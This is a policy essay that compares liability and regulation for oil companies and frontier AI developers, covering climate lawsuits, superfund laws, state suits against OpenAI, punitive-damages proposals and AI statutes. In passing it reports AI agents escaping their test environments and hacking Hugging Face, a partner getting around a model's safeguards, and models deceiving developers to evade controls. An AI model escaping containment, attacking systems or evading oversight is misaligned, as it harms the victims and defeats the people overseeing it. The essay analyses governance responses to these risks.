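In one respect the method suits climate change better than it suited DES. Only one or a few companies made the pills that Sindell's mother took, so most defendants were paying for an injury they had not caused. With climate change, every large producer has contributed to the warming that caused the injury, and the court only has to decide how much each contributed.

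Market-share liability suits AI poorly because a developer's sales are a poor guide to how dangerous its models are, whereas one maker's DES was much like another's. A developer with 3 per cent of the market might be responsible for almost none of the danger or for most of it. Investigators can also often identify the model that caused the damage, as they did after the Hugging Face break-in, and then a court doesn't need to divide liability among developers. The method might help if an attacker had used one of several similar open-weight models and destroyed the evidence. Even then, a judge would have to be willing to extend *Sindell*, and American courts have mostly refused to apply it to products other than DES.

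### Boulder against Exxon and Suncor

In 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor Energy, a Canadian company with refineries in the state. They allege that the companies increased fossil-fuel use and worsened climate change by producing the fuels and marketing them deceptively, leaving local taxpayers to pay for the effects of heat, wildfires and other damage. They want compensation under Colorado tort law, which covers negligence and other civil wrongs. In May 2025 Colorado's supreme court let the case proceed, and the companies appealed to the US Supreme Court.

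The justices heard the argument on 5 October 2026. Their main question was whether federal law stops a state court from hearing the case at all. They were not deciding whether the companies had deceived anyone. Justice Brett Kavanaugh said that four of the court's decisions since 1972 had made air and water pollution that crosses state lines a federal matter, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*. The companies and the Trump administration distinguish the state where pollution starts from the state where it does harm. They say that Colorado, as the harmed state, cannot apply its own law to emissions from elsewhere.

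Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, replied that the suit concerns deception, which the Clean Air Act does not regulate. If consumers knew the truth, he said, the companies could "continue to produce as much fossil fuels as they like". Justice Elena Kagan compared the case with those against tobacco companies in the 1990s and opioid makers more recently, which went ahead under state law. "This is chapter three," she said. The companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, answered that smokers had suffered much more directly from what tobacco companies told them. Kagan was not persuaded, but she also doubted that Boulder could separate its claims from emissions, as Woodruff reports in *Will Boulder's climate lawsuit proceed?*

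Kagan's doubt affects how much the companies might owe as well as jurisdiction. If the claim rests on deception, they should arguably pay only for the harm from the extra fuel that people burned because of the deception. If the deception raised consumption by 5 per cent, the $12 million in the earlier example would fall to about $0.6 million. Boulder would recover more if a court also held the companies liable for producing the fuel, but that part of its case looks most like an attempt to regulate emissions.

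The companies also warned that 90,000 municipalities could bring similar suits. They complained that the trial court had not required Boulder to link each defendant's conduct to specific injuries. Their lawyer called this an extraordinarily broad form of market-share liability. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied that they had not separately appealed that ruling, according to the National Law Review.

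The court may never decide these questions. It can normally review a state court's decision only when that decision is final, and Boulder's case has not had a trial. Justices Clarence Thomas, Sonia Sotomayor and Jackson all questioned whether the appeal had come too early. Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn from the case, which makes a tie possible. He gave no reason, but his latest financial disclosure listed shares in ConocoPhillips and Phillips 66.

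| Possible outcome | Effect on Boulder's suit |
|---|---|
| The court lacks jurisdiction | Continues in Colorado |
| The justices split 4–4 | Continues, but sets no national precedent |
| Boulder wins | Continues, and similar suits are safer |
| The companies win | Loses some or all of its claims, and similar suits are in danger |

The Boulder climate suit would still face many procedural hurdles before a jury heard it (Aspen Public Radio, *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*). As of 20 November, the Supreme Court had not ruled (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026, *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules*), and CBS expects a decision by the summer of 2027. More than two dozen similar claims may depend on it (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). In Washington state, for example, oil companies are trying to appeal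 a ruling that let two tribes pursue a climate suit (Riley, 2026, *Oil Giants Fight For Quick Appeal Of Tribal Climate Suit Order*).

### Charging companies by statute

Vermont and New York tried to avoid these difficulties by passing laws that charge companies for past emissions. Lawmakers modelled the laws on the federal Superfund programme of 1980, which makes polluters pay to clean up toxic waste. Vermont passed the first climate superfund law in May 2024, and New York's followed that December.

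New York's Climate Change Superfund Act applies to companies responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gases from 2000 to 2024. Together they would pay $75 billion over 25 years for work such as improving drains and roads. A state agency would set each company's bill in proportion to its emissions, so a company with 3 per cent of the covered emissions would owe $2.25 billion, or $90 million a year. The act imposes strict liability, so the state does not have to prove that anyone was careless or dishonest. It also would not have to trace a particular flood to a particular company.

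Two federal judges have blocked New York's Climate Change Superfund Act. On 31 August 2026 Brenda Sannes ruled for a group of 22 states, mining interests and business associations, including the American Petroleum Institute. She found "very little daylight" between the act and a lawsuit that New York City had lost in 2021, according to Mondaq's *U.S. District Court Strikes New York Climate Change Superfund Act*. On 23 September P. Kevin Castel ruled for the federal government in a separate case. Both judges held that the Clean Air Act preempts the state's law, and that charging foreign producers would interfere with US foreign policy. New York appealed against both rulings on 23 October, according to Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions* (2026).

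Senator Liz Krueger, one of the law's sponsors, told WXXI News (*Federal judge strikes down NY climate change law*, 2026) that Sannes had failed to distinguish a tort suit from a legislature's power to raise revenue. The objection has some merit, since states routinely tax companies without anyone treating the tax as a pollution rule. But New York based its charge on worldwide emissions, which made it much easier for the judges to see the law as regulating those emissions.

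Under these rulings, a state can also lose its power to charge for emissions even when the federal government does not want to limit them. The Environmental Protection Agency has withdrawn its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the basis for much of its climate regulation. Sannes held that the withdrawal made no difference, because Congress had left it to the agency to decide whether to regulate.

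Vermont's law remained in effect in October while a challenge to it continued, according to Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued*. Hawaii was still suing oil companies for damages, but a judge had dismissed a Michigan suit that accused them of conspiring to suppress renewable energy. In Mother Jones's *Judges keep striking down climate laws. Some states are fighting back* (2026), legislators in Minnesota, Washington and Connecticut said they still planned to pursue superfund bills.

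### A Peruvian farmer and the world's highest court

Courts outside the United States have gone further in accepting that companies might owe money for emissions. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a lake swollen by melting glaciers. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company that had never operated in Peru. Heede had estimated RWE's share of industrial greenhouse-gas emissions at 0.47 per cent, and Lliuya asked the company to pay about €17,000, the same share of the cost of flood protection.

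In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the claim, but it accepted that a large emitter could in principle have to pay for protection against climate damage, even on another continent. Lliuya lost because the court put the chance of a flood reaching his house in the next 30 years at about 1 per cent, which it considered too low. That test makes sense for one house, but if a court applied it to AI, a developer could impose a 1 per cent chance of human extinction over 30 years and owe nothing for precautions.

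Two months later the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what states owe one another over climate change. It said a state might break international law by failing to protect the climate from greenhouse gases, including by producing or subsidising fossil fuels or licensing exploration for them. States must also regulate private companies with due care. A state that breaks its obligations may owe compensation if there is a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the harm. The opinion is not binding and does not make companies liable. It is mainly useful against them indirectly, by giving citizens an argument for suing governments that fail to control them.

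### The states' cases against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. They accuse the company of lying about the safety of ChatGPT, which they say has encouraged users to harm themselves and others. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which draws on the newsletter Platformer, reports that the states relied mainly on consumer protection law because it bars a company from selling a dangerous product and lying about it. The cases may therefore depend on whether OpenAI told the truth. New Mexico used the same approach against Meta. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief.

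Oregon followed on 17 November, suing OpenAI for at least $2.035 billion on claims that include negligence, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for teenagers that many competitors lack. It is also likely to argue that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's answers as free speech, and that the people harmed were already in crisis.

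Most of these allegations concern individual users, but some of the suits also address larger dangers. Idaho accuses OpenAI of creating "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", as quoted in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The eight states want courts to stop the company from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values. Granting this would mean acting before the catastrophe. But the judge would have to decide whether a model was aligned, which METR's experts struggled to do even with access to Anthropic's internal evidence.

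California's suit of 16 November is narrower and rests on the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the break-in, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping from their test environment, and it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state claims that OpenAI misled the public and engaged in other unfair practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers a whole community. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the state had singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published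 independent reports.

The penalties could be tiny. California wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation. By the account in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The court could count violations differently, for instance one for each person who saw a misleading statement, which could make the total far larger. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it tests models. A court order on testing would do more for public safety than a $400,000 fine.

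### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent both companies subpoenas (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each subpoena is about 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

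FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests go on to hack somebody, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the agency can act before anyone is hurt. But it usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, so its main tool is an order that carries heavy penalties if the company breaks it.

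### When the bill is too large

All these cases depend on somebody surviving to sue and on the defendant being able to pay. Nobody could sue after extinction, so the prospect of a court judgment gives executives no additional reason to avoid it.

A global disaster that left survivors would bankrupt the company. Suppose that an AI system killed 10 million people. At $10 million per life, a little less than US government agencies use when they weigh the benefits of safety rules, the loss would be:

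10 million × $10 million = $100 trillion

A loss of $100 trillion is close to what the whole world produces in a year. According to CBS News, Anthropic's value was expected to exceed $1 trillion when it sold its shares. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for at most 1 per cent of the loss, even if its assets kept their value after the disaster, which they would not. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the most the company can expect to pay is $1 billion, so an executive who considered only legal liability would ignore 99 per cent of the expected harm.

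Oil companies have a milder version of the same problem. Callahan and Mankin estimate that ExxonMobil's emissions caused $1.91 trillion in heat damage, far more than the company is worth. But climate damage builds up over decades, so courts or legislatures could collect some of the money while the company is still earning it.

### Weil's answer: make the near misses expensive

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a way to make developers pay for catastrophic risk in advance. In a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that courts or legislatures should treat building advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. American law already treats blasting this way, so a company that uses dynamite must pay for the damage it causes, however careful it was.

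Strict liability matters for AI because nobody yet knows how to make a very powerful system safe. Under negligence, a claimant must identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. If no adequate precaution exists, the developer may win, even though it might have been wiser not to deploy the system. Strict liability gives developers a reason to invent better precautions or to wait. The European Union has moved partway toward strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, covers software and does not require proof of carelessness, but an injured person must still show that the product was defective.

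Strict liability alone does not solve the problem of a $100 trillion loss. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the claimant's own loss, when a smaller accident reveals that the developer was running an uninsurable risk. To see how this would work, take the system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the $100 trillion disaster. Suppose it also has a 20 per cent chance of causing a $50 million accident, and that the same fault lies behind both. If the smaller accident happens, the developer pays for the $50 million and also pays punitive damages of:

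$100 billion ÷ 20% = $500 billion

Before deployment, the developer faces a 20 per cent chance of paying $500 billion, or $100 billion on average. That equals the expected harm from the catastrophe, so the developer has a financial reason to fix the fault or hold back the system.

The idea is ingenious because it lets a court use an accident it can examine to put a price on a catastrophe it can't. Weil's rule is designed for accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which Christiano thought closely resembled the start of an AI takeover. But a court would need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and there are no settled methods for doing that. If one expert said 1 in 1,000 and another said 1 in 100,000, the award would be $500 billion or $5 billion, depending on which estimate the court accepted.

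US constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be constitutional. With actual damages of $50 million, an award of nine times that amount would be $450 million, less than a thousandth of what Weil's rule would require in this example. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and Weil wants to drop that requirement for these cases.

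Enormous awards could also discourage companies from disclosing accidents. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it because OpenAI came forward, but a developer facing a $500 billion bill might stay silent. The rule would need to be combined with mandatory accident reporting and whistleblower protection. The rule would also not address a danger that gave no warning.

### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

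Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that might have to pay for an accident has reason to inspect the developer and charge more for a dangerous system. This works well for car crashes because insurers have records of millions of them. They have no such records for AI catastrophes, which helps to explain Anthropic's warning to investors about insurance.

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers would not cover the worst accidents, and companies would not build reactors without cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with this by limiting what the industry would have to pay. In its present form, it has three layers:

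1. The operator of each large reactor buys about $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, whoever caused the accident. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers provide about $16 billion.
3. Liability stops there, and Congress decides whether to pay for the rest.

After a serious accident, victims do not have to prove that the operator was careless. The second layer resembles *Sindell* because companies pay for harm they did not individually cause, which also gives them a reason to watch one another. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants.

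A similar pool could be useful for AI. If the five largest developers each promised $20 billion, they could compensate the victims of a cyberattack that cost $100 billion. Each would also have a financial reason to worry about the others' safety, which might ease the race between them. But the pool would cover only a thousandth of a $100 trillion disaster. Even the nuclear scheme is small compared with the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident, which the Japanese government has estimated at well over $150 billion. The cap is also a subsidy, because the industry keeps its profits while the public carries the risk of the worst accidents. Insurance can therefore pay for medium-sized disasters and improve safety, but it can't make a developer bear the cost of a global one.

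### Bills to limit liability

In September 2026, three weeks before the argument in Boulder's case, Republicans in Congress introduced bills to shield fossil-fuel companies from climate suits. If one of the bills passed, Boulder might gain little from winning in the Supreme Court.

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from many civil claims over errors made when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products, if the developers publish certain technical information. A doctor can check a model's advice, which is an argument for this protection, but that argument doesn't apply to a model that escapes from a laboratory. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced three months later, would instead let people sue developers under federal law for defective AI products.

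A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion of property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

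The Illinois bill would reduce developers' liability for the largest harms, where they already have too little to lose because their wealth limits what they can pay. It also requires much less of developers than the nuclear scheme requires of reactor owners. Reactor owners accepted a cap on their liability in exchange for carrying insurance and paying into a shared fund, which victims can claim from without proving carelessness. Under the bill, a developer would earn its protection by publishing documents, and victims could be left with nothing if the developer was merely careless.

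## Should regulation single out these companies?

Courts mostly act after somebody has been hurt, which is too late for the worst catastrophes. A regulator can set rules in advance, but the law first has to specify whom the rules cover. The law can target a product, an activity or a company. American drug law targets products, so a firm with ten employees needs the same approval for a new medicine as a multinational. Speed limits target an activity and apply to anyone who drives. Much of banking law targets companies and holds the largest banks to stricter standards in nearly everything they do.

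Climate policies can target products, activities or companies. A petrol tax covers a product, a drilling permit covers an activity, and New York's superfund act covered companies, charging only the largest emitters. AI regulation could similarly target models, the ways people use them, or their developers.

### The case for regulating AI developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that laws on frontier AI should mainly cover developers. Their sample rule would apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion in a year on research and development of general-purpose AI.

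Most earlier proposals relied on the amount of computing used to train a model. Computing power is fairly easy to define and measure, and a high threshold automatically spares small developers, as CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out. When bigger training runs were the main source of progress, regulators could also see who was approaching the frontier by tracking chip purchases, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025).

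The link between the computing power used to train a model and the model's abilities has weakened. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 (1 followed by 26 zeros) operations to train. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. The small model beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics, but the bill almost certainly would not have covered it. Operations are also hard to count. If a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, for example, lawmakers have to decide whether the wasted operations count.

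A law could instead apply to any model found to be dangerous, for instance because it deceives its developer. But a developer could then stay unregulated by not looking for deception.

Rules about individual models would not cover dangers that don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a developer's secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the developer's safety systems. A company might also combine a capable model that lacks knowledge of biological weapons with a weaker one that has it.

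Regulating how AI is used instead covers too many people. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have made businesses assess AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans and similar opportunities. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer might have had to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Users also can't do much about a model that is deceiving them.

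One argument for singling out frontier AI developers is that they resemble banks more than drug companies. A drug company usually can't make a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank's careless decision can make a safe account risky overnight. An AI model's safety similarly depends on filters, monitoring and security that the developer has to maintain every day. The comparison with banks holds only while the developer runs the model, because a model whose weights have been published is more like a pill that has left the factory.

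A barrel of oil is also more like the pill, since it releases the same CO2 no matter who sells it. So the strongest reason for regulating AI by company doesn't apply to oil, where a rule about the product can cover most of the danger.

Ball and Ramakrishnan present their idea as exploratory, and it specifies only which companies would be regulated. Their duties could range from publishing test results to undergoing constant inspection, as nuclear power stations do.

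### How it worked for banks

After the financial crisis of 2008, governments singled out banks whose failure could damage the whole economy. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, publishes a list of these banks each year, and the 2025 list had 29. It scores banks on their size, complexity, cross-border business, links with other institutions and how hard they would be to replace. Banks on the list must fund more of their business with shareholders' money, so that shareholders absorb more of any loss. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a surcharge of 2 per cent needs another $20 billion of shareholders' money.

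Because the surcharge rises with the score, a bank can save money by becoming less dangerous. A similar score for an AI developer might combine its research spending, its models' abilities, how many people depend on those models and how much the company uses them internally.

A single threshold is simpler, but a risky company can more easily fall below it. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which American banks automatically faced the strictest rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion, below the new threshold, when it failed in March 2023. The government treated the bank as systemically important only as it was collapsing, when it judged the danger to other banks serious enough to protect all the bank's depositors.

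Companies can also challenge a designation in court. In 2016, the insurer MetLife persuaded a federal judge to cancel its designation, partly because regulators had not weighed the cost. An AI developer could bring a similar case, which would slow the regulator down but also protect companies from an arbitrary decision.

### Three laws and an invented developer

California, New York and the European Union already regulate frontier AI. Their laws all determine coverage first by the model, but the two American laws impose their heaviest duties only on large companies.

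| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
| Threshold for full duties | Over $500m revenue in previous year | Over $500m revenue in previous year | No revenue threshold |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |
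| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents and publish basic information about each new model, but the act's fines apply only to large ones. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, a threshold far below a global catastrophe.

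New York's law is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March (Davis Polk, 2026). The amended text also requires large developers to file a statement of who owns and runs them before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). They file it with a new office in the department that supervises New York's banks, and they share the cost of running that office. A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, 2026).

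The EU's law presumes that a model above its threshold poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) notes that the EU requires disclosures to regulators, while California requires public ones. The EU can also adapt faster. The European Commission can change the thresholds itself, while California's SB 53 requires only a yearly review, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

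Suppose a developer called Larkfield starts selling a model in all three places in 2027. It spends $1.2 billion a year on research and has little revenue so far. In 2028 it trains the model further, and this training counts towards the total in California and New York.

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | 4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Revenue in the previous year | $50m | $200m | $600m |
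| EU | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| California and New York | Not covered | Basic duties | Full duties |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The two American laws don't fully apply to Larkfield until 2029, although the model has not changed since 2028. Revenue is a reasonable test of whether a company can afford the paperwork but a poor test of danger, since a developer may have its most powerful model before it has many customers. Rules on how AI is used would add separate duties for Larkfield's customers. The EU act also has some rules of this kind, for instance for banks that use AI to decide who gets a loan.

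The EU and California differ more in their fines than in the duties they impose. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of that revenue, although a court could count several violations.

Neither state requires a developer's safety plan to be adequate. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, criticizes existing laws for lacking this requirement. A company can also weaken its plan if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 therefore makes a developer's safety commitments enforceable but lets the developer choose them.

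California's reporting rule also has a gap. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face might not have counted as a "critical safety incident", because most of the act's categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. One category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but it excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. That was a mistake, because people need to catch this kind of danger early.

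### Washington's improvised licence

The US has no federal law of this kind. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models before release. *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026) calls the order narrower than many in Washington had expected. The legal website Just Security explains that Trump could not have made approval compulsory without authority from Congress.

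Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop a release, barring all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls can restrict showing sensitive technology to foreigners inside the United States as well as sending it abroad. Because the ban covered foreigners living in the country and Anthropic's own foreign staff, the company switched the models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

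The government acted after a partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, as NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports. The same month, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit GPT-5.6 initially to "a small group of trusted partners", but said this should not become the norm.

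The Commerce Department lifted the ban on 30 June. In a letter that Frenkel and Swanson describe in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*, the department said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and help the government develop standards for future models. It reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

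The government could therefore take a model away from everyone within days, but its legal authority was doubtful. An essay for the Harvard Law Review suggests that export law may be a "strained fit", partly because the administration had withdrawn the rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled items in May 2025. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the decision followed no formal test or agreed threshold. It adds that the government's motive is hard to judge because of its quarrel with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its AI.

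The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. A developer that knows the government can switch off its models has good reason to cooperate.

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of protection that the companies accepted:

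1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any unintended hacking.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord has no penalties. Trump planned to appoint about ten people to oversee it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord's text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later.

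Other laws could make the promises partly enforceable. If a large developer writes the four layers into its California safety plan, the state can fine it for ignoring them. A company that lies to customers or investors about its audits could also face a lawsuit. But a developer that decided to skip the outside auditor, and said so, would probably not be liable to anyone.

### Rules for oil producers

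Governments have more settled ways of regulating fossil fuels. The best known is a carbon price, which makes somebody pay for each tonne of CO2. The EU collects it from power stations and factories. A government could instead collect it at the well, mine or port, which would mean dealing with hundreds of companies rather than millions of motorists. At $50 a tonne, the imaginary company described earlier, which pumps a million barrels a day, would owe:

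135.6 million tonnes × $50 = $6.8 billion a year, or about $18.60 a barrel

A fossil-fuel company would pass much of a carbon price on to its customers, which is partly the purpose, because people burn less fuel when it costs more. A carbon price also does not have to single out large companies, since the operator of the smallest well pays the same rate as Saudi Aramco.

Some governments limit extraction instead. In 2020 Denmark, then the EU's largest oil producer, cancelled all future licensing rounds in the North Sea and set 2050 as the end of production. In 2023 Ecuador's voters chose to stop drilling in part of the Yasuní rainforest. These limits apply only to particular places, so companies can still drill elsewhere.

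The third method is a duty to store carbon. Myles Allen, a climate scientist at Oxford, and several colleagues have proposed that anyone who extracts or imports fossil fuel should have to bury a rising share of the CO2 it will produce, until the share reaches 100 per cent. If the share were 10 per cent and storage cost $100 a tonne, the imaginary company would pay:

10% × 135.6 million tonnes × $100 = $1.4 billion a year, or about $3.70 a barrel

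At 100 per cent, the company would pay ten times as much, if it could find enough storage. All the capture projects now operating can handle roughly 60 million tonnes a year, less than half of what this company's oil releases. The proposal comes close to Henry Shue's principle that a company must make a harmful product safe or replace it, but most of the equipment it requires does not exist yet.

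The EU has adopted a weaker version that does single out companies. Its Net-Zero Industry Act of 2024 requires oil and gas producers to provide storage for 50 million tonnes of CO2 a year by 2030, though they don't have to fill it. The European Commission divided the task among 44 producers according to how much oil and gas they had extracted in the EU, so a company with 3 per cent of the output has to provide storage for 1.5 million tonnes a year.

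### Five tools in two industries

If oil companies and AI developers belong in one regulatory class, the same tools should work on both. The table takes five common ones.

| Tool | Industry | What a regulator would measure | Who pays | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Oil | Drilling sites and safety plans | Producer | Drill in another country |
| | AI | A model's abilities and safeguards | Developer, and customers who have to wait | Use the model only internally |
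| Levy | Oil | Tonnes of carbon | Mostly people who buy fuel | Import goods made with untaxed fuel |
| | AI | Computing power or revenue | Developer and its customers | Train in another country |
| Disclosure | Oil | Production and emissions | Producer, but not much | Sell dirty assets to a private firm |
| | AI | Tests, incidents and internal use | Developer, but not much | Avoid looking for problems |
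| Outside audit | Oil | Meters, leaks and stored CO2 | Producer | Hide small leaks |
| | AI | Whether the safety controls work | Developer | Pick a lenient auditor |
| Production limit | Oil | Barrels or tonnes extracted | Producer in lost sales, buyers in higher prices | Rivals elsewhere pump more |
| | AI | Computing used to make models more capable | Developer in lost progress | Relabel the research |

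A licence is the most powerful of the five because the regulator can refuse it. An AI licence would have to cover training or internal use as well as release, or it would miss the models that most worry employees at Anthropic and OpenAI. New York's filing requirement only creates a register, since the statement companies file covers ownership and contact details rather than safety.

A levy works much better for oil than for AI, because a charge per tonne roughly matches the harm. A charge on computing would apply equally to a model that designs medicines and one that breaks into banks. A levy is still a sensible way to pay for an AI regulator, as New York intends to do.

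Disclosure reveals less about AI than about oil, because AI developers report only on the tests they chose to run. SB 53 also lets them remove trade secrets and security details, although they must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years.

Auditors have more to contribute in AI than in fossil fuels, because satellites can spot a large methane leak without the company's permission, but outsiders need a developer's permission to inspect an unreleased model. In September 2026 California passed the first American laws on who may audit AI. An auditor may not check its own earlier work, or use anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company in the past year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). But no developer has to hire an auditor. Broadband Breakfast's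 *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that legislators left compulsory audits out of SB 53, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, predicted that they might return. On 18 November the state published recommendations that include emergency powers and continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona (2026) in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

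A production limit has a different problem in each industry. A barrel of oil releases as much CO2 in 2040 as in 2026, so a limit on barrels doesn't weaken over time, but other countries can replace some of the missing oil. A limit on computing for AI research would weaken as methods improve. If a developer's methods become twice as efficient, it can do the same research with half the chips, so the regulator would have to keep lowering the limit to hold research at the same level.

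### What the thresholds miss

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule would not cover a developer that spends $900 million a year on research, however dangerous its models were. California's legislature acknowledged this kind of gap in SB 53, finding that smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, may pose a catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

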